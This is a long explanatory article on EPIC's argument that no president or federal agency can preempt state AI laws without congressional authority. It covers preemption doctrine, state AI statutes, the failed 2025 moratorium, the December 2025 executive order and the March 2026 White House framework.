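# EPIC's argument that no president or federal agency can erase state AI laws

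## Preemption, state AI laws and EPIC

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group in Washington, says the Trump administration has no power to override state laws on artificial intelligence, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, published by the trade news site Broadband Breakfast on November 29, 2026. The administration wants a single, light national standard for AI, and since December 2025 it has tried to hold back state laws with an executive order, funding conditions, agency proceedings and a lawsuit. EPIC argues that only Congress can displace state law, and Congress has passed no AI statute that does so. The question goes to a new Congress, with a Democratic House, in January 2027.

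Preemption is the legal doctrine under which federal law displaces state law. It shapes the rules for drugs, banks, airlines, cars and most other large industries, and the dispute over state AI laws depends on a few of its distinctions.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution. The clause makes the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties the "supreme Law of the Land", and it does not list presidential orders. Judges in every state must follow this supreme law even where state law conflicts with it. Justia's *Task of the Supreme Court Under the Clause*, an annotated text of the Constitution, describes the Court's main job under the clause as checking whether a state law is compatible with the policy in a federal statute.

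Agency rules are a harder case. In *Federal Preemption* (2023), the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, accepts that explicit language in a regulation can displace state law, as a statute can. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that Congress must have authorized the regulation. David Rubenstein and Michael Ramsey, both listed in Georgetown Law's *Related Citations*, would not let agencies displace state law at all, because they read "Laws" in the Supremacy Clause as statutes that Congress has passed. Courts have not gone that far. In practice, then, "only Congress" includes agencies to which Congress has given the power.

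Express preemption, the plainest kind, occurs when a federal statute explicitly states which state laws it displaces. For example, if Congress enacted a statute saying that no state may require safety tests of AI models, that wording alone would displace a state testing law.

Field preemption requires no such sentence. It applies when federal law regulates an area so fully that courts infer Congress left the states no room in it. Suppose Congress created a federal license for medical AI, with detailed rules on training data, testing, sale and recall, and never mentioned the states. A court could well strike down a state law requiring a separate license. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals, among other areas.

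Conflict preemption applies when a particular state rule clashes with a particular federal rule. If federal law told chatbot companies to keep children's conversations for a year, and a state told them to delete the same conversations within thirty days, no company could obey both, so the state's rule would give way. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court does not require literal impossibility. The Court has found it impossible to comply with both rules even where a company could have avoided the conflict by asking a federal agency for permission or by taking its product off the market.

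Courts also find a conflict when a company could obey both laws but the state's law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A two-year state waiting period might do that if Congress had passed a statute to speed AI hearing aids to market. Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas has rejected this branch, called obstacle preemption, as inconsistent with the Constitution because it lets judges strike down state laws over federal purposes that appear nowhere in a statute's text. This branch also matters most here. Ropes & Gray picked it as the likeliest theory behind Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 (the December order), in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

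The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) that the Constitution lets Congress regulate individuals, not states, so a preemption clause has to give private parties a right or a duty under federal law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 meets this requirement. It forbids states to enact laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier." Although this sounds like an order to the states, the Court reads it as giving airlines a right to do business free of such laws. If Congress simply ordered states to stop legislating on AI, courts would likewise have to be able to read the order as giving private parties a right or a duty.

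The other, procedural rule is that preemption takes effect only when someone raises it in a lawsuit and a court agrees. Ropes & Gray advises that companies must keep complying with the state law until then.

### The presumption against preemption

When the intent of Congress is unclear, states can invoke a rule of interpretation that favors them. Since *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* in 1947, the Supreme Court has said that federal law does not supersede the states' historic police powers unless that was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress." Police powers are a state's general powers to govern for health, safety and welfare, and they include consumer protection. States have long overseen consumer protection, as Brennen notes in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, and many state AI laws build on it.

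A 1988 U.S. Supreme Court case about gasoline bears closely on AI. Congress had controlled petroleum prices and supply in the 1970s and then let the controls lapse. When Puerto Rico's Department of Consumer Affairs regulated the market itself, oil companies argued that Congress had replaced federal controls with a federally guaranteed free market, which no local regulator could disturb. The Court disagreed. It held that Congress may create such a regime, but that courts should not assume it has done so without a clear and manifest purpose. The airline statute is an example of such a purpose. There is so far no federal statute on AI, and the gasoline case suggests that this absence alone does not displace state laws.

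States cannot rely too heavily on the presumption against preemption, though. The Supreme Court has called it a cornerstone of preemption law, but the Congressional Research Service lists seven decisions between 2000 and 2013 in which the Court found preemption without applying it. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Court declined to apply it to shipping, which the federal government had long regulated. Nine years later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court applied it to drug labels, even though the federal government had regulated them for more than a century.

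A 2016 decision suggested that the presumption against preemption does not apply in express preemption cases. By 2023 four federal appeals courts had adopted that view, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and the Tenth, which covers Colorado. The Third Circuit still applied the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated. The presumption is therefore most useful to states now, while the federal government has to argue that preemption is implied. If Congress passes an AI statute with an express preemption clause, judges in much of the country may read that clause without favoring the states.

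### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

Congress can displace some state law on a subject and leave the rest. Suppose it required AI developers to report serious incidents within ten days. Under floor preemption, the federal rule is a minimum, so a state could require a report within five days but could not allow twenty. Under ceiling preemption, the federal rule is also a maximum, so a state could not require five days either, and the deadline would be ten days everywhere. Consumer groups usually want floor preemption. Public Citizen's *Preserving State Consumer Laws* argues that most federal rules on finance, public health and safety should be "the floor, not the ceiling."

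Small differences in wording decide whether a federal statute sets a floor or a ceiling for state law. Several statutes set a ceiling by barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In a case about meat inspection, the Supreme Court read that phrase to displace state rules even where a company could comply with both sets. A bar on state laws "covering" the same subject as a federal rule is narrower than a bar on laws "related to" it. Many statutes also contain a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the statute does not displace, and courts have to interpret those lists too. The Congressional Research Service warns that implied preemption can still displace a state law that a statute's express preemption clause does not cover.

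### The state laws at stake

The state laws that the administration wants to restrain have little in common beyond their subject. Those that affect the largest AI developers concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 53, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, requires developers of these models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law the same year. The aim, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, is to keep a model from causing a catastrophe such as a biological attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack. Illinois followed in 2026 and added independent audits of whether developers keep to their own policies. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation,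 approves of at least the basic design. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Other laws regulate automated decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending and insurance. They often distinguish the developer, the company that builds an AI system, from the deployer, the company that uses it on people. Colorado's 2024 act, the broadest, required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination." In May 2026, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law based on notifying consumers. Texas instead prohibits building or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, describes a near-total collapse of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination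 in 2026. Narrower rules filled part of the gap. At least six new laws restrict how health insurers use AI, and Connecticut and Nebraska limited AI-driven pricing.

Chatbots were the most active subject of state AI legislation in 2026. By July 1, legislatures had passed 14 laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, or on similar products. Democrats controlled the government in six of those states and Republicans in eight. Most of the laws make operators warn users that the chatbot is not human and address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The parties differ mainly over age checks and parental supervision, on which Republican bills tend to be stricter. States have also sought to restrict deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images, video or audio of a person. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission*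 (2026) cite an Arizona bill that makes digital impersonation a crime and an Arkansas bill that adds penalties for sexual deepfakes.

State AI laws most often require disclosure. Laws in Utah, New York, Washington, Colorado and California require companies, in varying circumstances, to tell people that AI played a part in a decision or produced what they are looking at.

Counts of state AI laws vary by source. EPIC takes its figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures' database, which covers bills on almost any aspect of AI. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, published its own totals in *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and Brennen's center keeps a separate tally of enacted laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* includes only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, so its numbers are much smaller.

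| Count | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 2024 | 634 | 99 |
| *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| EPIC | 2025 | over 1,200 | no figure |
| EPIC | 2026, to July | about 1,400 | no figure |
| Brennen | 2025 | no figure | 159, in 46 states |
| Brennen | 2026, to July 1 | no figure | 109, in 29 states |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2025 | 210 | 20 |

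The 2026 figures do not cover the end of California's session. California has since enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a December release from the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The association, whose members are technology companies, says nearly every state with a 2026 session introduced AI legislation, and it wants a consistent national approach instead.

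Bill counts are a poor guide to what companies have to do. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has cited 1,200 bills as a sign of fifty states going in fifty directions, but only about 12 percent of the bills in MultiState's 2025 count became law. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) found that 26 of the 136 laws in an earlier MultiState count directly regulated AI companies. Still, a few laws can bind a whole industry if the right states pass them. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

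### EPIC and Alan Butler

EPIC has worked on privacy and civil liberties since 1994, through research, advocacy and litigation. It campaigns for rules against harmful, opaque or unaccountable uses of AI by companies or governments. It also defends the state laws on their merits, arguing in its comments to the Federal Trade Commission that Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies broke their voluntary safety commitments, and that state legislators had to step in because Congress did not. EPIC is therefore an interested party, and its account of the state laws as narrow and reasonable deserves the same caution as the industry's account of them as a burden. Its constitutional argument is separate, because whether a president can displace a state law does not depend on whether the law is a good one.

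Alan Butler, the lawyer who makes that argument most often in public, joined EPIC in 2011. He ran its litigation and its amicus program, which files briefs in cases where EPIC is not a party, before he became executive director and president. The Supreme Court cited one of his briefs in *Riley v. California*, the unanimous 2014 decision that protected cell phones from warrantless searches. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC, under Butler, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the December order.

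## EPIC's case that only Congress can displace state AI laws

Butler (2025) set out the argument most fully in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, an op-ed for Tech Policy Press, four days after President Trump signed the December order. He argued that the administration could not use an executive order to block states from regulating AI, and that Congress, which could do so by statute, had failed once and was failing again.

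The December order mostly assigns work to federal agencies, as EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) explained the day after the signing. The Justice Department was to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to identify states with "onerous" AI laws and try to deny them some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to issue a policy statement, which explains how an agency reads the law but is not a binding rule.

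### The argument as four premises

Butler goes through these instructions one at a time and asks where the power for each would come from. The reasoning is easier to test as a set of premises. In their strongest form, drawn from the op-ed and from EPIC's later filings, they are:

1. Preemption comes from law that Congress makes.
2. A president has no power of his own to cancel a state law.
3. A federal agency has only the power that Congress gave it.
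4. Congress has given neither the president nor any agency power to displace state AI laws.

If all four are true, nothing the White House or the agencies do can preempt a state AI law until Congress passes a statute.

Under the Supremacy Clause, preemption has to start with Congress. In its July 2026 comments to the FTC, EPIC adds that the Constitution places all lawmaking power in the legislative branch. But a state law can also fail without any federal statute if it violates the Constitution itself, and EPIC's argument gives a state no defense against that kind of claim. Elon Musk's company xAI made such a claim in April 2026, when it sued over Colorado's AI act under the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

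Butler writes that the president lacks authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban state AI regulation. The quoted word refers to the title of an early draft of the order, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy." The signed version has a milder title, and Butler reads it as having no direct effect on any state law. EPIC's *Trump signs executive order on ‘national framework’ for AI regulation* (2025) quotes John Davisson, EPIC's director of litigation, who points out that the order does not "identify any legal authority" for the executive branch to preempt state laws. EPIC took the same line in March 2026, when the White House published its recommendations to Congress for an AI statute. EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) notes that the recommendations, on their own, change no existing federal or state law.

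Some opponents of state AI laws also think agencies have limited power to preempt them. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, considers preemption of "intrusive and potentially destructive" state AI laws necessary. But in a filing made six weeks before the December order, TechFreedom (2025) insisted that such preemption "must come from Congress, not the FCC." It expected courts to reject FCC preemption of state AI laws that do not directly affect communications networks. Because TechFreedom favors preemption, its filing is stronger support for EPIC's argument than another statement from EPIC would be, although it covers only one agency and leaves open what the FCC could do about laws that do affect networks.

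EPIC's argument depends mostly on the claim that Congress has given no one the power to displace state AI laws. This is also the hardest claim to prove, because it requires showing that none of many different statutes grants that power. Butler goes agency by agency, saying that the FCC's authority covers communications providers, that the FTC's consumer protection power would not displace the state laws in question, and that the Justice Department has no standing to challenge existing state laws. He also assumes that the Commerce Department cannot add conditions to broadband money by itself. These four claims rest on different bodies of law, so one could be wrong even if the others are right.

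Congress has passed no statute that preempts state AI laws as a group, but an older federal statute that never mentions AI could still displace a particular state rule. Butler allows for this, describing preemption under existing statutes as an ordinary defense that a company might raise when a state sues it.

### The ten-year moratorium

EPIC relies heavily on what Congress has declined to do. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on states making or enforcing AI laws. The bill was moving through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets legislation pass the Senate without the 60 votes it usually needs. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, then introduced a nearly identical moratorium in the Senate.

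Alvarez (2025) gives the fullest history of the proposal in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the ban. Under both versions, states could not enforce laws that limited or regulated AI, but they could keep laws that "facilitate" it. Alvarez argues that this distinction would have been nearly impossible to apply consistently, and that the definitions covered virtually any computational tool. Cruz's version lacked the House version's exemption for criminal laws, so it could have blocked a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

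The text then changed several times in a few weeks. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether a provision fits the reconciliation rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more explicitly to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet networks. The bill added $500 million to the program. But according to Alvarez, the new wording still banned state AI regulation outright and probably put the program's full $42.5 billion at risk. Cruz lost support in his own party as a result. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans valued their states' AI laws and objected to endangering popular internet grants.

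One of the objectors was Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, she and Cruz agreed on June 30 to a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws. The deal collapsed the same day. Blackburn said the language would still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and she joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in proposing to remove the ban. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removal.

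Outside the Senate, 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general also objected. EPIC joined more than 140 organizations in opposing the ban, which Butler called "a gift to Big Tech". Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* reports that large technology companies had pushed for it.

The 99 to 1 vote overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Butler writes that 99 of Cruz's "fellow senators" voted the provision down, but Cruz himself was one of the 99. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* notes that he voted to strike his own proposal once the deal had collapsed. Blackburn did not reject preemption in principle either. She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed preemptive federal laws on children's safety and privacy. Cantwell, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation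 Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, welcomed the result partly because it left room to work on a federal framework. Alvarez, who did not favor the ban, concludes that it failed because of drafting flaws and the attempt to fit it into reconciliation, and denies that nearly all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws. EPIC can cite the vote as proof that this ban never became law, but it is much weaker evidence of what the Senate would do with a better drafted one.

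### The defense bill

Cruz said in September 2025 that the moratorium was "not at all dead." By mid-November, House Republican leaders were considering adding it to the defense authorization bill. Congress passes that bill every year, which makes it attractive to sponsors of proposals that would struggle to pass alone. President Trump publicly backed the idea on November 18. The next day, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws.

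David Sacks led a late White House push to include the provision, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. Opposition again crossed party lines. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on November 25, several Republican governors objected, and Butler reports that the leaders drafting the defense bill did not want the provision either. On December 2 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it. But he added that supporters were "still looking at other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it a terrible provision and said it should stay out.

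This failure is weaker evidence than the July vote because no chamber voted on the provision, and Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) found it unclear what the text would have been. Its sponsors evidently lacked the votes or the goodwill to attach it to a must-pass bill. Trump signed the December order nine days after Scalise spoke, and Butler reads the order as an implicit admission that the legislation was doomed.

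Butler accepts that Congress could displace state laws if it had the votes, and the prospect worries him. In the week of the order, a House committee was considering 18 online safety bills, including modified versions of two children's bills that would bar any state law that "relates to" their provisions. Butler argues that nearly every rule for a technology company relates to its data or design practices, so courts could strike down state laws far outside the bills' apparent subject. EPIC's constitutional argument would not help the states if such a bill passed, because Congress itself would be displacing their laws.

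### Whether asking for a statute concedes the point

Butler argues that because the administration and its allies in Congress keep seeking new restrictions on state AI laws, they must be "aware that current law does not meaningfully limit those laws."

This argument has some merit, because an administration confident that existing federal law already displaced state AI laws would have less reason to spend a year asking Congress for a ban. The December order also directs the president's advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. That instruction seems inconsistent with any claim that agencies could displace those laws on their own.

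But people often seek a statute for a power they think they already have, because a statute removes doubt. Preemption under existing law works through lawsuits, one state law at a time, while an express preemption clause could settle most of the same questions at once. Supporters have given this sort of reason. Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (January 2026) praised preemption as a way to secure a "single, predictable standard" and asked Congress for a temporary version. Someone could sign that letter while believing that many state AI laws are already unlawful, or that existing law displaces a few of them and Congress should displace the rest.

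Even if Butler is right about what officials believe, their belief does not settle the law. A court deciding a preemption case would look at the federal statute and the state law, and would give little weight to the administration's private estimate of its chances. Butler's inference works as political criticism and as a reason for suspicion, but it cannot replace examining each agency's powers.

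Butler applies the same reasoning to broadband money, where it is weaker. He assumes the Commerce Department cannot withhold the money from states with disfavored AI laws, since the "main aim" of Cruz's bill was to impose such a restriction by statute. But according to Alvarez's history, the House version was a plain nationwide ban, Cruz's first draft mentioned BEAD only in passing, and the tie to funding grew after the parliamentarian objected. The funding condition therefore seems more like a way to get a ban through reconciliation than the purpose of the bill. Butler may still be right that the Commerce Department lacks this power, but Cruz's drafting is poor evidence for it.

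### EPIC's responses by date

EPIC has repeated its argument at most stages of the dispute, before several different audiences:

- December 12, 2025: EPIC said the December order offered no solutions and focused on undermining state laws.
- December 15, 2025: Butler argued in the op-ed that a president cannot eliminate state laws.
- December 18, 2025: EPIC and two other groups told the FCC that Congress had given it no jurisdiction to preempt state AI rules, as EPIC (2026) later reported.
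- January 15, 2026: EPIC filed similar comments alone in a second FCC proceeding, on wireless networks.
- March 20, 2026: EPIC called the White House's legislative recommendations an "AI company wish list."
- May 14, 2026: EPIC reaffirmed its support for state authority as Colorado replaced its AI act.
- July 31, 2026: EPIC urged the FTC to rescind its policy statement on state AI laws.
- December 1, 2026: Butler told a Washington panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

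Broadband Breakfast's own description of EPIC as contesting "every federal preemption move" is slightly overstated. In the Colorado post, for instance, EPIC reported that the Justice Department had moved to join xAI's lawsuit, but did not argue that the department lacked the right to do so. In the op-ed, Butler had expected the department to join companies' cases, and had objected only to the idea that it could challenge state laws by itself.

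### What EPIC wrote and what the headline claims

The claim that no president or agency can "erase" state AI laws is Broadband Breakfast's paraphrase of EPIC's position. The paraphrase is fair regarding the president, since Butler said nearly the same thing about eliminating state laws, but it goes further than EPIC's most careful statements about agencies.

To support its claim that no federal agency can erase state AI laws, the article quotes a line from the July comments: "The FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law." The article omits the end of the sentence, which says the FTC cannot do so "by taking on a senseless, politically charged interpretation of its authority" over unfair and deceptive practices. EPIC (2026) quoted the whole sentence in its own announcement the same day. In the full sentence, EPIC objects to one method, which is stretching Section 5 of the Federal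 Trade Commission Act, the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, to reach state AI laws. That leaves open whether the FTC could displace a state law by using a power that Congress had clearly given it.

EPIC shares the blame with the outlet, because other lines in the same comments are as broad as the headline. EPIC denies that the FTC has authority to "directly preempt state law" and says the agency "lacks any authority" to stop states from protecting their residents against AI harm. Taken literally, these claims are too strong, since an agency can displace state law where Congress has authorized it to. For example, if Congress told the FTC to write rules on AI in advertising and said that those rules would override conflicting state laws, the state laws would give way even though the FTC wrote the details.

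In its filings to the FCC, EPIC avoids this problem by arguing that Congress did not grant the commission jurisdiction to preempt state AI regulations. EPIC thereby accepts that Congress could have done so. EPIC should be held to this version of its argument, that a president or agency needs authority from Congress to displace state law and that Congress has not supplied it for state AI laws. The headline makes the first claim sound like an absolute ban on agency preemption and omits the second, on which a court would spend most of its time.

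### EPIC's policy reasons

EPIC also thinks states should keep regulating AI, whoever has the power to stop them. Butler calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and EPIC told the FTC that legislatures have learned from one another's AI bills and that Congress could learn from them too. Butler says regulation of complex systems should start small and keep adjusting. He thinks a moratorium would do the reverse, because it would clear away state rules before anyone had proposed a replacement. The idea of states as laboratories has Republican supporters, including Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative who wants AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He used the same phrase on the December panel.

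Colorado is an awkward case for this argument. Legislators tried and failed to amend the state's AI act in a regular session and a special session in 2025, then replaced most of it in 2026 before it took effect. This could be called the adjustment Butler recommends, but EPIC regretted the result because the new law drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement to assess an AI system's impact. A state's freedom to experiment includes the freedom to weaken its own rules. Colorado did so under pressure from a lawsuit that the Justice Department had moved to join, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the state's own reconsideration.

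Butler's other policy reason is that there is "no evidence" that AI companies are unable to comply with existing state laws. He adds that the companies have not been excluded from state politics, having put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees in 2025. In its comments to the FTC, EPIC cites California, which has among the most AI laws of any state and is still home to most of the country's technology and AI companies.

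This is a reasonable answer to anyone who says compliance is impossible, but most complaints are about cost. A company can stay in California for its engineers and investors and still find the state's rules expensive. Alvarez, who sides with the states, grants that small AI firms' worries about complying with many different laws "may not be baseless." Also, few state AI laws had taken effect when Butler wrote, as Alvarez had noted a month earlier, so there had been little time for evidence to appear that companies were either struggling or coping.

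## The case for one national AI standard

The most common argument for a single national AI standard is that complying with many different state laws is costly. As Ropes & Gray recounts, President Trump made this argument in the December order, complaining of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. When he announced his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he had already said he would prefer one federal standard that overrides all the states. *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, ties this goal to competition with China. On this view, American companies should be free to try things first, and any delay in the United States helps a foreign rival.

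### Whether one state can set policy for the rest

Supporters of a national standard also fear that the strictest state's laws will end up applying nationwide. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argue that the most restrictive state laws effectively bind any business that operates in all fifty states. In its proposed policy statement of July 2026, the FTC warned of rules "imposed by certain anti-innovation State governments on the rest of the country."

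The complaint that California sets the rules for the whole country partly undercuts the complaint about a patchwork. If companies everywhere build their products to California's rules, they follow one set of rules instead of fifty. The remaining objection is that a voter in Ohio has no say over the California legislators who decide how a nationally sold AI system works, whereas Congress answers to voters in every state.

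The objection is strongest for laws on AI development. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's rules on training or testing affect users in every state. Companies can more easily vary a chatbot's warnings or features by location. Ropes & Gray suggests that AI models may even be easier to restrict by location than ordinary internet content.

R Street analyst Adam Thierer predicted in 2025 that California and New York would lead in shaping national AI policy. *Debunking The Deregulators*, a fact-check by Winters and Weiland (2025) for the Consumer Federation of America, disputed the idea that big Democratic states would dominate. Evidence for both views has emerged since. California, New York and Illinois led on frontier models, but Republican-run states passed more than half of the companion chatbot laws enacted in the first half of 2026.

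### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the administration turned its arguments into a list of requests to Congress. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for the preemption of state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." States could no longer:

- regulate AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate and tied to foreign policy and national security;
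- unduly burden people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI;
- penalize developers when someone else uses their models to break the law.

States would keep their laws of general applicability, which apply to everyone and not only to AI companies. The White House counts laws that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers among these. States would also keep their zoning powers over data centers and other AI infrastructure, and could set rules for their own use of AI in areas such as policing and public schools.

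Under these terms, a state could still prosecute a company that used a chatbot to defraud its customers. California's SB 53 would probably not survive, because it places safety and reporting duties on developers. The outcome for hiring laws is less clear. Employers may lawfully sort job applications by hand, so a state law requiring notice only when AI sorts them would survive only if the notice is not an "undue" burden, a term the White House does not define.

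The White House asks for little federal regulation to replace the state laws it wants Congress to preempt. Its most concrete proposals concern children. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also asks that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and that they consult developers when planning for any dangers. It does not ask Congress to make developers publish safety frameworks or report incidents, as California does, and it opposes creating any new federal body to write AI rules. For frontier developers, this would be ceiling preemption with almost no federal requirements, and states could not impose stricter ones.

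Some supporters of preemption had wanted a national framework in return. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus, formed after the fight over the moratorium, that Congress should not preempt state AI laws without enacting one. The foundation welcomed the White House document as the beginning of such a framework.

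### EPIC's reply to the framework

EPIC responded the same day. Butler called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." EPIC objects most specifically to the exemptions, which cover general consumer and child protection laws but do not mention the newer privacy and AI laws that states have written to address the risks of AI.

An analysis on the legal site Lawfare finds the same possible gap in the exemption for children. On one reading, states could keep enforcing general laws that also apply to AI, but Congress would override child safety laws written specifically for AI, which could include many of the companion chatbot laws. The White House's wording is ambiguous because it lists "particular laws to protect children" among the laws of general applicability. Senator Blackburn's draft AI bill is clearer and would preserve state laws that give minors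 stronger protections.

EPIC also complained that the framework does not mention general privacy protections or AI companies' use of personal data. It is right about general privacy protections but slightly overstates the second point. The White House does ask Congress to affirm that existing limits on collecting children's data apply to model training, though it proposes nothing similar for adults.

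EPIC called the recommendations vague and said the strength of any resulting bill would depend on its details. That is fair, but it also limits what anyone, including EPIC, can conclude about the framework. According to Keith, Butler questioned on the December 1 panel whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. If they do not, the White House's plan to rely on them without creating a new regulator is a weak substitute for state enforcement.

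### Clashing duties and differing definitions

The technology industry's case is more practical than the White House's. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the same panel that "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective." He said what matters is whether the country has a harmonized national approach. He warned that state laws can impose conflicting duties and may define AI products differently. He also said the costs fall hardest on small businesses, some of which may leave states where compliance is too hard.

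His example of clashing duties was age verification. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but also restrict the collection or retention of the personal information that could prove them. For a companion chatbot that has to keep out users under 16, the simplest check is to ask for a photo of a driver's license.

If the law restricts only retention, the company can comply with both requirements by checking the license, recording that the user passed, and deleting the photo. But the evidence will be gone if a regulator asks a year later for proof that the checks worked. If the law forbids collecting identity documents, the company has to use another method, such as a parent's statement. A regulator may consider that too weak to count as verification, and then the company has to break one rule or stop offering the chatbot there.

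When the two requirements come from different states, the company can often run a strict check in one state and collect less data in the other, though this is expensive. The conflict is hardest to avoid when both requirements apply to the same user, but then a single state has usually written both and could fix the problem itself.

Congress would face the same trade-off between strong proof of age and privacy. The White House wants age checks that are "commercially reasonable" and "privacy protective," and gives parental attestation as an example. Attestation collects less data but provides weaker proof. A federal statute could settle the matter nationwide only by displacing state laws that demand stronger proof, so states that consider a parent's word inadequate would lose their stricter checks.

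Differing definitions cause a less obvious problem. Suppose one state defines a companion chatbot by its purpose and another by its ability to remember past conversations. A homework tutor with a memory might fall under the second law but not the first, and its maker would need legal advice in both states before changing any code. Schruers raised a similar point about independent audits, which Illinois now requires of large frontier developers and Utah legislators are considering. He said lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure, and suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Without a shared definition, a company could pass an audit in one state and fail in another.

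CCIA has had little success with this argument so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026 because it risked creating a "fragmented regulatory environment." Lamont signed the bill. When the White House published its framework, Schruers welcomed its urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach could invite legal challenges. CCIA (2026) urged Congress to focus on innovation and on deploying AI at scale.

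### Small firms and competition

Complying with a new law takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than a large one's, because a lawyer charges about as much to read the statute for a firm of ten people as for a firm of ten thousand. Engine, which represents start-ups, considers inconsistency between state laws a bigger problem for them than any single rule. Huddleston (2025), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state laws raises costs, particularly for smaller companies, and leaves consumers with fewer options.

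Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat, is an unexpected supporter of a national standard. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer told Congress that Polis had asked it to preempt state AI laws such as Colorado's own 2024 act, which Polis said would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers." This complaint is more persuasive from Polis than from a trade group because a governor has an obvious interest in keeping his state's power to regulate.

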